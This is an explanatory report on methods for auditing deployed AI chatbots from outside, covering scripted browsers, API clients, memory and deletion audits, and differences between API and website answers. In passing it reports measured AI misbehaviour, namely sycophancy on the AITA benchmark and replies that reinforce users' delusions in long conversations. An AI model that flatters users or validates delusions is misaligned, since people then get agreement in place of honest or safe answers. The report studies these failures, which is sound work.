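# Auditing commercial AI services with scripted browsers, API clients and AI agents

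## What does it mean to audit an AI service automatically?

An automated audit is an outside test of a deployed AI service in which software sends the requests and records the answers. The service may be a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a narrower tool, such as a retailer's online shopping assistant. The auditor prepares a set of requests, sends them in bulk, sometimes daily for weeks, and scores the answers against a standard. Auditors have used the method to measure how often chatbots get the news wrong, whether they serve speakers of some dialects worse than others, and which publishers they cite.

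Such an audit is a black-box test, in which the auditor sees only the inputs and outputs and has to infer the rest. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) adopts a definition that requires an AI audit to be independent, to include stated expectations for the system, and to aim at accountability. The auditor needs those expectations to score the answers. For example, warfarin thins the blood and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so an auditor who asks "Can I take ibuprofen while I am on warfarin?" might decide beforehand that a passing answer must warn of bleeding and refer the person to a doctor or pharmacist.

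A company can test its own chatbot more easily than an outsider can in most respects. Its staff can read the hidden instructions, search the logs, try a version before release and switch off one component at a time. An outsider can do little of this. But the company also decides which results the public sees, and Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that independent audits are better placed to produce public reports.

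The difference between an audit and a benchmark is less clear. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers usually run on a model to compare it with other models. An audit tests a service that people use, which includes more than a model. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised English dialects and that typing errors widened the gap. A score for the underlying model could not have shown this, because companies build chatbots by adding instructions, further training examples and content moderation to a model. An audit can use the same questions as a benchmark. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) typed standard benchmark questions into chatbots' public websites, which made their study an audit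 because it tested the services people use.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) distinguishes governance audits of the organisation behind a model, audits of the model itself, and audits of the applications that others build on it. Automated audits from outside cover the model and the application. Which of the two an auditor is testing depends on how the requests reach the service.

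### API client, scripted browser, AI agent

An API client is a program that sends requests to a model through an API, the programming interface for developers, and receives raw text. To ask about warfarin, the auditor names a model and attaches the question, and can also set the degree of randomness or turn on web search. The program can send thousands of these requests in parallel, and the answers come back as data that can be scored. However, an API client does not reach the product that a patient would open on a phone, which includes the company's own instructions, memory of earlier chats and on-screen warnings.

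A scripted browser does reach that product. It is an ordinary web browser controlled by a program that follows fixed steps. The program opens the site, signs in with a test account (one the auditor created to stand in for a user), starts a new chat, types the question, waits for the text to finish and copies it. The auditor gets the answer roughly as a member of the public would, including any links. But the auditor has less control, because a chatbot's website offers no setting for randomness and does not display its hidden instructions. The work is also slow. Wang and colleagues could not send questions in batches through the browser as they could through the API, so they replaced six benchmarks totalling 28,659 questions with a distilled version of 858.

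An AI agent is a language model that controls a browser and chooses each step itself. The auditor gives it a goal, such as finding out whether an elderly father on warfarin can take something for his back pain. The agent can close an unexpected pop-up or reply if the chatbot asks about the dose, whereas a fixed script can't answer a question its author did not foresee. But the auditor has less control over the wording. Two agents with the same goal may phrase the question differently, so a difference between the answers may come from the agents rather than the service.

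### What lies between the question and the answer

In *Caught in the Cascade*, Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh complain that audits tend to examine either the bare model or the finished application and miss the "middle layers" that change the user's input and the model's output. Wang and colleagues list nine layers that can each plausibly affect a result. The table follows their list, and the examples in its last column are invented.

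| Layer | Web interface | API | What it might do to the warfarin answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Text box, possibly with some processing | Text in the developer's own format | A pasted list of medicines loses its line breaks |
| Account and routing | Subscription tier, experiments on groups of users | The developer's account | A paying user reaches a different model |
| Memory and context | Earlier chats, custom instructions | Only what the request contains | The answer allows for a kidney problem from last month's chat |
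| System prompt | Hidden instructions from the company | None by default; the developer can write one | Advice to see a pharmacist appears or disappears |
| Settings | The company's defaults for randomness and reasoning | Partly under the developer's control | The wording varies more, or the model reasons for longer |
| Serving machinery | Scheduling, caching, rate limits | Similar parts, perhaps under other rules | A busy service returns an error |
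| Model | Whatever version runs behind the product's name | A named version | A newer version knows of more drug interactions |
| Tools | Web search may start by itself | Off unless the developer turns them on | The answer rests on a page from this morning |
| Filters and display | Possible checks on the text, then links and layout | Raw text, though a filter may already have acted | A standard warning replaces the answer |

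An auditor can hold some of these layers constant, for instance by turning off memory and opening a new chat for every question, but cannot control others. Wang and colleagues could not observe the serving infrastructure or confirm that the website and the API ran the same version of a model. They call the second problem a central limitation of their study.

The system prompt is a layer that matters, but outsiders mostly cannot read it. The Stanford-led paper *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the products it studied, only xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude have published system prompts. Grok's prompt describes its knowledge as continuously updated, while Claude's gives a cutoff date and instructs the model to admit that it often cannot know about later events. Instructions like these could change how each product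 answers a question such as whether a regulator recalled a medicine last week, even if the underlying models were equally well informed. The paper does not attribute the differences it measured to the prompts, because the companies' training data, search systems and settings also differ.

That caution applies to black-box work generally. If the bleeding warning appears in nearly every answer in March and in half of them in April, the company may have changed the model, the system prompt or a filter, or web search may have begun to favour a different page. Urman (2024) cites a distinction between functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, and impact audits, which examine its outputs for bias and other distortions. An outside audit of a commercial chatbot is nearly always an impact audit. It can establish that the warnings became rarer, which might matter most to a patient,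 without establishing why.

### From housing tests to chatbots

The word "audit" comes here from social science more than from accounting. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed to treat internet platforms in the same way and described five designs:

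- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they saw, or users agree to share their records.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends repeated queries to the platform and stores the results.
- In a sock-puppet audit, programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts.
- In a crowdsourced audit, recruited people do what the sock puppets would have done.

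Sandvig and colleagues (2014) doubted the value of reading code, since an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it receives. They thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, largely because they expected auditors who used programs to face legal trouble. Automated audits of chatbots are nevertheless based on the scraping and sock-puppet designs. An audit with an API client is a scraping audit in the 2014 scheme, although the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research institute, lists the API audit as a separate method. A scripted browser with a test account is a sock puppet, and so is an AI agent, though it can act more freely.

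Scraping, as Sandvig and colleagues describe it, involves no random assignment, so it shows what a platform returns without isolating a cause. Sock puppets can differ in a single respect, as the résumés differed in a name, and a consistent difference in treatment then points to that respect. Chatbots have blurred the distinction between the two designs, because an API request can itself contain an invented patient's age or dialect. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) warned that simulated users may not resemble real ones, and that without a comparison against real users nobody can tell whether an effect extends beyond the artificial profiles. For example, an hour-old test account that has asked only about warfarin is unlikely to resemble a real patient's account.

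Early audits targeted search engines, online shops and social media feeds. *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern* lists Google Search, Amazon and Facebook's news feed among the systems that prompted the Northeastern University researchers' work. Such systems return results that a program can count, such as ranks, prices and advertisements. In one early example, a journalist at The Atlantic queried Netflix's web addresses one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.

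A chatbot answers in prose, so auditors need a rule for turning each answer into a score, and the result depends partly on that rule. For example, they must decide whether "check with your doctor first" counts as a warning about bleeding. Identical requests can also receive different answers, a property known as non-determinism, so auditors need repeated runs, and the natural finding is a rate, such as a warning in 46 of 50 runs. Auditors must also separate refusals, in which the service declines to discuss medicines, from collection failures, in which the program recorded no complete answer, perhaps because the connection dropped. Refusals are data about the service, but collection failures are missing data and should not be counted as bad answers.

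### Who audits, and one audit in detail

Academic groups are not the only auditors. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers wrote their guide for regulators, who are gaining powers over online platforms and need ways to check whether companies meet their obligations. News organisations want to know how chatbots use their reporting. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union have examined AI assistants across several markets, and the Columbia Journalism Review compared how eight AI search engines cite their sources. Firms such as Profound track which brands and websites chatbots mention, for clients who want to appear more often. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) also includes affected communities and ordinary users among possible auditors. It requires an adversarial audit to be transparent and public, so a commercial tracker that keeps its questions and scoring private would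 not qualify, even if its numbers were sound.

The news audit by Suzgun and colleagues illustrates the scale that automation permits. They tested how accurately chatbots answer questions about events only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, their software collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service. Six chatbots then answered the same questions in parallel, with web search on. In total, the audit produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

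Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6% correct, while Grok 4 scored 95.0%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. As Suzgun and colleagues note, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its lead of less than a point over Grok 4 means little. The gap between languages was much larger. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. In a smaller English-language test with 100 questions per model, the researchers added a false detail to each question, and the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%.

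Multiple-choice questions avoided the problem of scoring prose, but they had drawbacks. GPT-5 once explained correctly that India's foreign intelligence agency belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but lost the point because it put the letter of another option in the answer field. More seriously, the options helped the models choose the right answer. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

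The paper's methods section and appendices show that the audit queried the chatbots through APIs. They list developer identifiers such as "gpt-4o-mini-search-preview", report setting randomness to zero where possible, and mention queries from servers in the United States. The audit therefore tested the companies' models with the companies' own search tools, but not the full consumer products. This is easy to miss because the paper's introduction refers to the web interfaces that hundreds of millions of people use, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, calls the systems "user-facing".

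The API let Suzgun and colleagues ask the English-language questions again with search turned off. Accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the models depended on search for fresh news. They also infer that ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, is the least accurate of the leading ones on breaking news, but their data show this only for GPT-5 through the API. Both Wang and colleagues and Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that a model can behave differently in the web interface. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the Hindi result, because a search from an American server may favour English pages more than the same search from India would. To learn what a reader in Delhi gets, an auditor would have to put the Hindi questions to the web interface from India.

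## How does a scripted browser question a chatbot and record its answers?

A scripted browser can easily type questions, but it also has to keep one question from influencing the next and detect when an answer is incomplete or missing. Wang and colleagues wrote six programs, called collectors, to gather answers from the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six controlled ordinary, visible Chrome windows. The description of the collector is detailed enough to follow a run from start to finish.

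### From the account to the question

A run begins with new accounts, because an old one may hold chats and preferences that shape the answers. Wang and colleagues created eleven: five on ChatGPT Enterprise, three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro. All accounts with the same company had the same plan and visible settings, because differences between runs might otherwise come from some plans having a better model. The researchers ran every question five times and rotated the runs among the accounts, so that one account that was treated unusually could not determine the result. They also compared three accounts per company on 200 questions and found no significant differences, although one ChatGPT account scored 90.7% and the other two scored about 94%. ChatGPT Enterprise is a plan for organisations, so people on the free plan may get different answers.

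A person then logs in to each account by hand. Login pages often ask for a code from a phone or show a puzzle meant to stop programs, and a script that fails these checks can lock the account. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran into such lockouts while setting up *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of chatbots' long-term memory, so their program gives a person up to 2,000 seconds to log in and then continues alone. The collector built by Wang and colleagues also checks that the chat box is available before it starts. Without that check, a program could keep typing questions into a login page.

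Each session needs its own browser profile, the folder where Chrome keeps cookies and other site data. If two test accounts shared a profile, the second login might replace the first, or the site might link the accounts. The collector used new profiles for every run and kept them until the run ended, so the accounts stayed logged in.

The next step is to turn off memory and tools. If memory stays on and question 12 mentions that the user takes warfarin, the chatbot may warn about bleeding in its answer to question 40, even though that question never mentions the drug. The auditor would then credit the chatbot with a warning that a new user would not have received. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and chat history, and deleted stored conversations at the start of each run. They also switched off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's website had no switch for web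 search, so they began every Gemini question, on the website and through the API, with a request not to use it. This is a weaker control because the model can still search, yet they list tool use as a layer that is identical on the website and the API.

Before every question, the collector opened a new chat, which kept earlier questions out of the model's context, and selected the model again. If a site returned to its default model in each new chat, a program that selected the model only once would record most of its answers under the wrong model's name. Some sites offer temporary chats, which can serve a similar purpose. The research assistants in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, who copied and pasted messages by hand, used ChatGPT's temporary mode so that one conversation would not affect the next.

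Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they asked each question in a fresh chat. They say they did in the main text and in their description of the collector. But in an appendix on robustness checks, they say the main runs sent all 200 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, one after another in a single browser session, so that later questions arrived with conversation history. If so, early answers could have influenced later ones. To test for this effect, the researchers sent each BBQ question on its own in three further runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1%, compared with 84.0% in the main runs, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7%, compared with 93.9%. Neither difference was significant, so the conflict probably matters little for these two systems on BBQ. The researchers did not repeat the check for the other five systems. The collector's code, which they released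 with the paper, should show which description is right.

Even entering the text can cause problems. One website turned long pasted questions into file attachments, which changed what the chatbot received, so the collector typed them instead. Replika, a companion chatbot in the memory audit, rejected text that a program inserted directly, so Jarin and colleagues had to enter it character by character.

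The last step before submission is to synchronize the sessions. If the company updated the model between a test of the website and a test of the API, the results could differ even if the two behaved alike at any given moment. Wang and colleagues avoided this with a barrier, a point in the program where every parallel session waits until all of them are ready. Each browser session opened its chat, selected the model and prepared its question, while the API clients prepared theirs. They then all sent their requests within seconds of one another.

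The barrier synchronises queries to a website and its API, but not always queries to different models. For HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the researchers tested the two GPT models and Claude Haiku on 24 May, and the remaining Claude and Gemini models between 11 and 18 March. Many smaller studies have no synchronisation. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* collected answers from five chatbots over five days and recommends synchronised or randomised queries for future work.

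### From the answer to the file

Chatbots display their answers piece by piece, so the program has to detect when an answer is complete. If it copies the text too early, it may save "You can take ibuprofen" and miss "but only if your doctor agrees". The collector checked the page twice a second and waited for two separate signs that the site had finished. Jarin and colleagues read Gemini's text repeatedly until two consecutive readings matched, with a limit of five readings. Their method does not depend on the site's buttons and icons, which a redesign can change, but a long pause mid-answer could look like the end.

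Wang and colleagues then saved the complete page and extracted the answer later with a separate program. This takes more storage than copying the text, but a mistake in extraction does not require a new run. The program kept the chatbot's final reply and removed whatever the website had added, such as buttons, model labels and duplicate text.

Leftover text from the web page can distort a score. One benchmark in the study asks whether a Reddit poster behaved badly, and its original scoring script checks only the first five characters of the reply for the verdict. Text from Claude's website could begin with the label "Claude responded:", which would have pushed the verdict past the fifth character. The API returns only the model's text, so the scoring error would have looked like a real difference between the website and the API. The researchers removed the label and searched the first 150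 characters instead.

A run may last for days and will probably stop before it finishes, so the collector filed each page by model, benchmark, question and run, never overwrote a file, and skipped finished questions when it restarted. Auditors don't have to build all of this themselves. *GIScholarBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' overconfidence about research in geographic information science, used a browser extension that reads questions from a file, sends them to the chatbots' websites and exports the responses after each question.

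### Refusals and failures

If no answer appeared within 90 seconds, the collector refreshed the page once. If an answer was still incomplete after 600 seconds, it opened a new chat, selected the model again and resubmitted the question. It retried failed logins up to five times with increasing delays, and it logged other errors before moving on to the next question. If the site blocked the automation, the session ended. Without time limits, one frozen page could hold up an entire run, but a limit that is too short would mostly lose long answers, which may come from the hardest questions.

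The collector asked again when a run failed, but not when the chatbot refused to answer. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer the warfarin question in four runs out of ten. A program that kept asking until it got advice would record ten answers and no refusals, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the chatbot always gives advice.

Even when the files include refusals, the results may not count them. Wang and colleagues excluded refusals and other replies with no recognisable answer when they calculated accuracy. This made little difference to their benchmarks, where only 71 of 102,048 responses received no valid score. In an audit of medical advice, however, refusals could be the main finding, and the same rule would leave them out.

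### A memory audit, which needs the website

Memory was a source of error for Wang and colleagues, but Jarin and colleagues wanted to study what chatbots keep about their users, how much of it users can see, and whether deletion works. They could not use the companies' APIs because these do not include the long-term memory feature. To remember a user, a chatbot product may save facts in a separate store, part of which usually appears on a settings page, or it may look up the user's earlier chats.

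The researchers invented two personas, each with 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, including health, finances, family and preferences. They opened free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika and let the personas chat. Each persona had about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns, in which it mentioned the attributes while asking for ordinary help, for example with an email or a lease. It never asked the chatbot to remember anything. The audit took about 400 hours over June and July 2026 and produced about 3,800 sessions.

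The main difficulty was telling whether the chatbot had remembered a detail about a persona or guessed it from general knowledge. If a persona takes a common painkiller and the chatbot later names it, either is possible. Jarin and colleagues therefore used marker values, which are rare but plausible details such as an unusual illness for someone of the persona's age. A chatbot that names the right rare illness almost certainly got it from the account. To choose the values, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how improbable each one was. For an identifier such as a social security number, they generated 100 random values in the correct format and picked one of the least probable.

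Marker values work less well for attributes with few possible answers, such as marital status, because a chatbot that guesses "single" will often be right. An auditor could measure this guessing with a control account that never received the persona's details. If that account gave the right marital status in 30% of its answers, the auditor would know how much guessing to allow for. Jarin and colleagues report no such control. They labeled wrong values separately from correct ones, but this does not show how many of the correct ones were lucky guesses.

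To find out what the services had stored, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They checked the memory page, asked the chatbot what it remembered, and then asked about each attribute by name. An attribute counted as stored if any of these methods revealed it. On average, the services had stored 48.9% of the attributes, ranging from 31.3% for Claude to 80.7% for ChatGPT. The stored details included health and financial information, and even Claude had stored every financial attribute.

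The chatbots stored more when a user's text happened to contain words like "remember". In a second set of accounts, the personas pasted in their own text with such words, such as an email, and asked for help with it. The average share stored rose to 57.6%, and Copilot's rose from 39.8% to 65.1%.

For the deletion test, the researchers removed both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours because companies say deletion can take time, and asked again. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing chatbots' memories, points out that a deleted fact can survive in chatbot replies that refer to it indirectly, so it is important to delete whole chats.

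The table shows results for accounts without memory cues. An attribute counts as shown or revealed if it appeared at least once. The columns on correct answers give the share of all replies to the specific questions that contained the right value. Some figures were calculated from differences and averages in the paper.

| Service | Attributes shown on the memory page | Attributes revealed by specific questions | Correct answers with saved memory kept | Correct answers 48 hours after full deletion |
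|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

Jarin and colleagues conclude that memory pages show users only part of what the services keep. On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more attributes than the memory page did. The gap varied widely between services. Claude had none, while the memory pages of Gemini and Copilot showed nothing. The questions can't identify the source of the extra information, which might be a hidden store or remnants of chats that the service had not finished deleting.

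The researchers also conclude that deletion is unreliable on all five services. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT, which still disclosed details that are very hard to guess, including an approved work visa, ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from parents. The evidence is weak for Claude, whose 0.6% rate corresponds to about three correct answers out of roughly 500. Without a control account, those could have been guesses. Claude's rate was 5.0% in the accounts with memory cues. For Gemini, the option to delete all saved memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only follow the steps for deleting chats.

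Copilot's results are the strangest. Full deletion barely changed its rate in accounts without memory cues, but cut it from 33.3% to 1.9% in accounts with them. A service that ignored deletion would not produce this pattern. Perhaps deletion failed or took longer on some accounts, and with only two personas, a problem on one account could shift the figure. More personas and a second check some weeks later would help to distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion.

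### What a report must record

If someone repeats an audit six months later, the service will probably have changed, so the answers may differ even if the procedure is the same. The report has to contain enough detail for readers to tell a change in the service from a change in the method. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, found that none of the studies it covered described the model in enough detail for others to reproduce the experiment.

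In response to such problems, medical researchers developed CHART, a checklist with 12 items and 39 subitems. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* describes how 531 stakeholders helped revise it. One completed copy, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, shows that the checklist's items on questioning require studies to report the access route, the date and place of the queries, whether each prompt had a separate chat, and all of the chatbot's responses.

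Some researchers also keep evidence of the model's name and the date, because a checklist does not prove that either is correct. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared ChatGPT with intensive care specialists. The researchers kept a dated PDF of every chat and archived the original on ChatGPT's server, which adds its own timestamp. At the start of each session, they also took a screenshot showing the model's name and the computer's clock.

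An audit with a scripted browser needs the CHART details and several more, because the program makes decisions that a reader cannot see in the answers. A usable report would include:

- **Accounts:** the number of accounts, their age and plan, and how the auditor distributed the runs among them.
- **Service:** the website or app, the model name on the page, and the settings for memory, web search and other tools.
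- **Time and place:** the date and time of every request, and the city and country it came from.
- **Questions:** the exact wording, including any added instruction such as the one for Gemini, the order of the questions, and whether each had a new chat.
- **Program:** the versions of the browser and the collector, how the program entered text, and how it decided that an answer was complete.
- **Failures:** the time limits and retry rules, with separate counts of refusals, collection failures and discarded runs. Wang and colleagues, for example, disclose that they replaced the HellaSwag runs that lacked an instruction to answer with a single letter.
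- **Files:** the saved pages, without the account holder's details, and the code that collected them, extracted the answers and scored them.

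## Do answers from an API match what users of the product get?

Answers from an API often differ from what users of the product get. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups sent the same requests to a company's API and to its website, and the answers differed in accuracy, flattery, caution about sensitive subjects and the sources they cited. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depended on the product and the question. An auditor who chooses the API because it is faster therefore can't assume that the results describe the product.

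### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

Wang and colleagues made the most extensive comparison. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, they used their collector to run nine benchmarks on the websites of seven systems, and they sent the same questions to the closest matching API models. The systems were GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking on ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. They asked each question five times on the website and five times through the API.

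On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the website, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and the API was ahead in 40 of those. The two exceptions were GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag and BBQ, where the website did better.

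The table shows average scores for the seven systems. The last column gives the lowest and highest gap for any single system, and a minus sign means the website scored higher.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Website | Gap in points | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.2 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 | 0.1 to 5.0 |
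| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations of a text | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 | −3.1 to 3.3 |
| MMLU | Questions from 57 academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 | −0.4 to 4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 | 0.0 to 8.7 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two candidates fits a blank | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 | −1.7 to 19.0 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 | −2.5 to 4.6 |
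| AA-Omniscience | Expert facts from six fields | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 | 1.7 to 9.8 |
| AITA | Sycophancy in moral disputes | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 | −3.0 to 28.4 |

AITA, the sycophancy test, has by far the largest gap between the API and the website. It uses 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each pair has an original post, whose writer forum users thought was in the right, and a version rewritten so that the poster is in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it says the poster was in the right both times, because it then seems to side with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API but only 44.2% on the website.

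A model could pass every AITA pair by condemning every poster, so the gap shows that the websites cleared posters more readily, but not that the API models judged the disputes better. AITA also raises the mean gap across the nine benchmarks from about 2.3 points to 3.4. An auditor measuring knowledge or reasoning should probably expect a gap closer to 2.3 points than to 3.4, while one studying flattery should expect a larger gap.

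The gap on WinoGrande depends heavily on one system. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% on the website, while no other system lost more than 7.4 points. Its scores also varied far more than usual across its five website runs, which all took place on 8 March. This looks more like a problem in some of the runs than a steady property of the website. Perhaps ChatGPT served a different model for part of that day or to some of the accounts. Repeating the runs on another day would have helped to find out.

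The websites were also less consistent than the API. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question receive the same score, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the websites. Most of this difference came from the two ChatGPT systems, for which agreement was 5.6 and 3.9 points lower on the websites. For the other five systems, it was 0.7 to 1.6 points lower.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the API ranks the systems in the same order as the websites do. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience. On GSM8K, all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, so tiny changes could reorder them. On AA-Omniscience, scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the API and websites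 gave almost the same order. An API ranking is therefore fairly safe to rely on when the systems' scores are far apart, but nearly useless when they are close. On BBQ, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% against 93.9%).

The paper claims that switching from the API to the website can degrade performance as much as downgrading a full model version, but the comparison behind this claim is weaker than it sounds. Through the API, the scores of GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring which version did better. The newer version, GPT 5.4 Instant, scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so the 4.5 points don't measure how much a user loses by going back to the older one.

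### Can API settings reproduce the website?

If auditors could make an API behave like the website, they would not need scripted browsers. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by changing the system prompt, the randomness and the amount of reasoning.

The researchers used system prompts that circulate publicly as the chatbots' hidden instructions, though these may be incomplete or out of date. They added the prompts to the API requests for five systems and repeated all nine benchmarks. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, making the API answers about as inconsistent as those on the websites, where agreement was 94.8%.

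There was no useful improvement in the accuracy gap. The paper's main text gives a mean absolute gap of 6.5 points before and 6.4 after, but the detailed results in the appendix average 3.8 points before and 4.2 after.

The sycophancy results show why. If the published prompts explained the gap, adding them should have moved every API score towards the website's score.

| System | API | API with published prompt | Website |
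|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The system prompt nearly closed the gap between API and website results for GPT 5.4 Thinking, overcorrected for Gemini, and widened the gap for Claude Opus. An auditor who had tested only GPT 5.4 Thinking might have concluded that the prompt explained the whole gap. On HellaSwag, the published prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's API score from 88.3% to 63.0%, further from the 91.3% it scored on the website.

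The researchers next varied two settings that control how randomly the model chooses each word. They tested four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, with three runs per setting, and found no significant change in accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Changing the amount of reasoning significantly affected accuracy in one combination out of eight, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where it varied by 2.2 points.

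These tests left out AITA and WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest. They also compared small and large amounts of reasoning, but did not formally compare reasoning with no reasoning, a difference that appears to matter more. GPT 5.4 scored between 85.5% and 87.1% on HellaSwag with reasoning off, and between 92.1% and 94.4% with it on. If a website sometimes skipped the reasoning, its users could get noticeably worse answers, and no choice of reasoning budget in the API would reproduce them.

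Another possible cause is routing, in which a company sends some accounts or requests to a different version of the model. The comparison of accounts did not rule this out for ChatGPT, whose accounts differed by up to 3.2 points on BBQ, about as much as the average gap between API and website. The difference between accounts was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08). Claude and Gemini accounts differed by at most 1.2 points.

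Even when every question had its own chat, Claude Haiku still scored well below 88.8%, its API score, on the website version of BBQ, so earlier questions in the same chat can't explain the gap. The time of day and the day of the week explained almost none of the variation in any system's results. The remaining explanations include a different version of the model, a filter, and routing that the checks did not detect.

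### Long conversations

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues tested long conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories, rather than short benchmark questions with fixed answers. The language model Kimi K2 played a trusting user and talked to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on ChatGPT's website and through an API. It used 14 opening messages. In one, the user says that the lift has twice stopped at the floor they were thinking of. With two models and two access routes, this made 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

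Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
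| Helpful behaviour | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

Testing only through the API would have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Harmful behaviour fell by about 85% between the two models through the API, but by about 69% on the website. The drop was larger through the API because GPT-4o looked worse there than on the website and GPT-5 looked better.

The study gives fairly strong evidence of a gap between the API and the product for GPT-4o, because the difference is large compared with its uncertainty. It suggests a gap in the opposite direction for GPT-5, but that evidence is much weaker. The difference in harmful behaviour is only 0.3, with a standard error of roughly 0.8, so it could easily be chance. The difference in helpful behaviour is larger but not conclusive with 14 conversations on each side.

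Even for GPT-4o, the cause is uncertain. The API requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers and may have affected the answers. OpenAI's documentation presents the two API models as the ones behind ChatGPT. However, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API does the same. If this happened during the test, other models wrote some of the website's "GPT-4o" replies. That would have moved the website's GPT-4o scores towards those of GPT-5, and the scores do lie in that direction.

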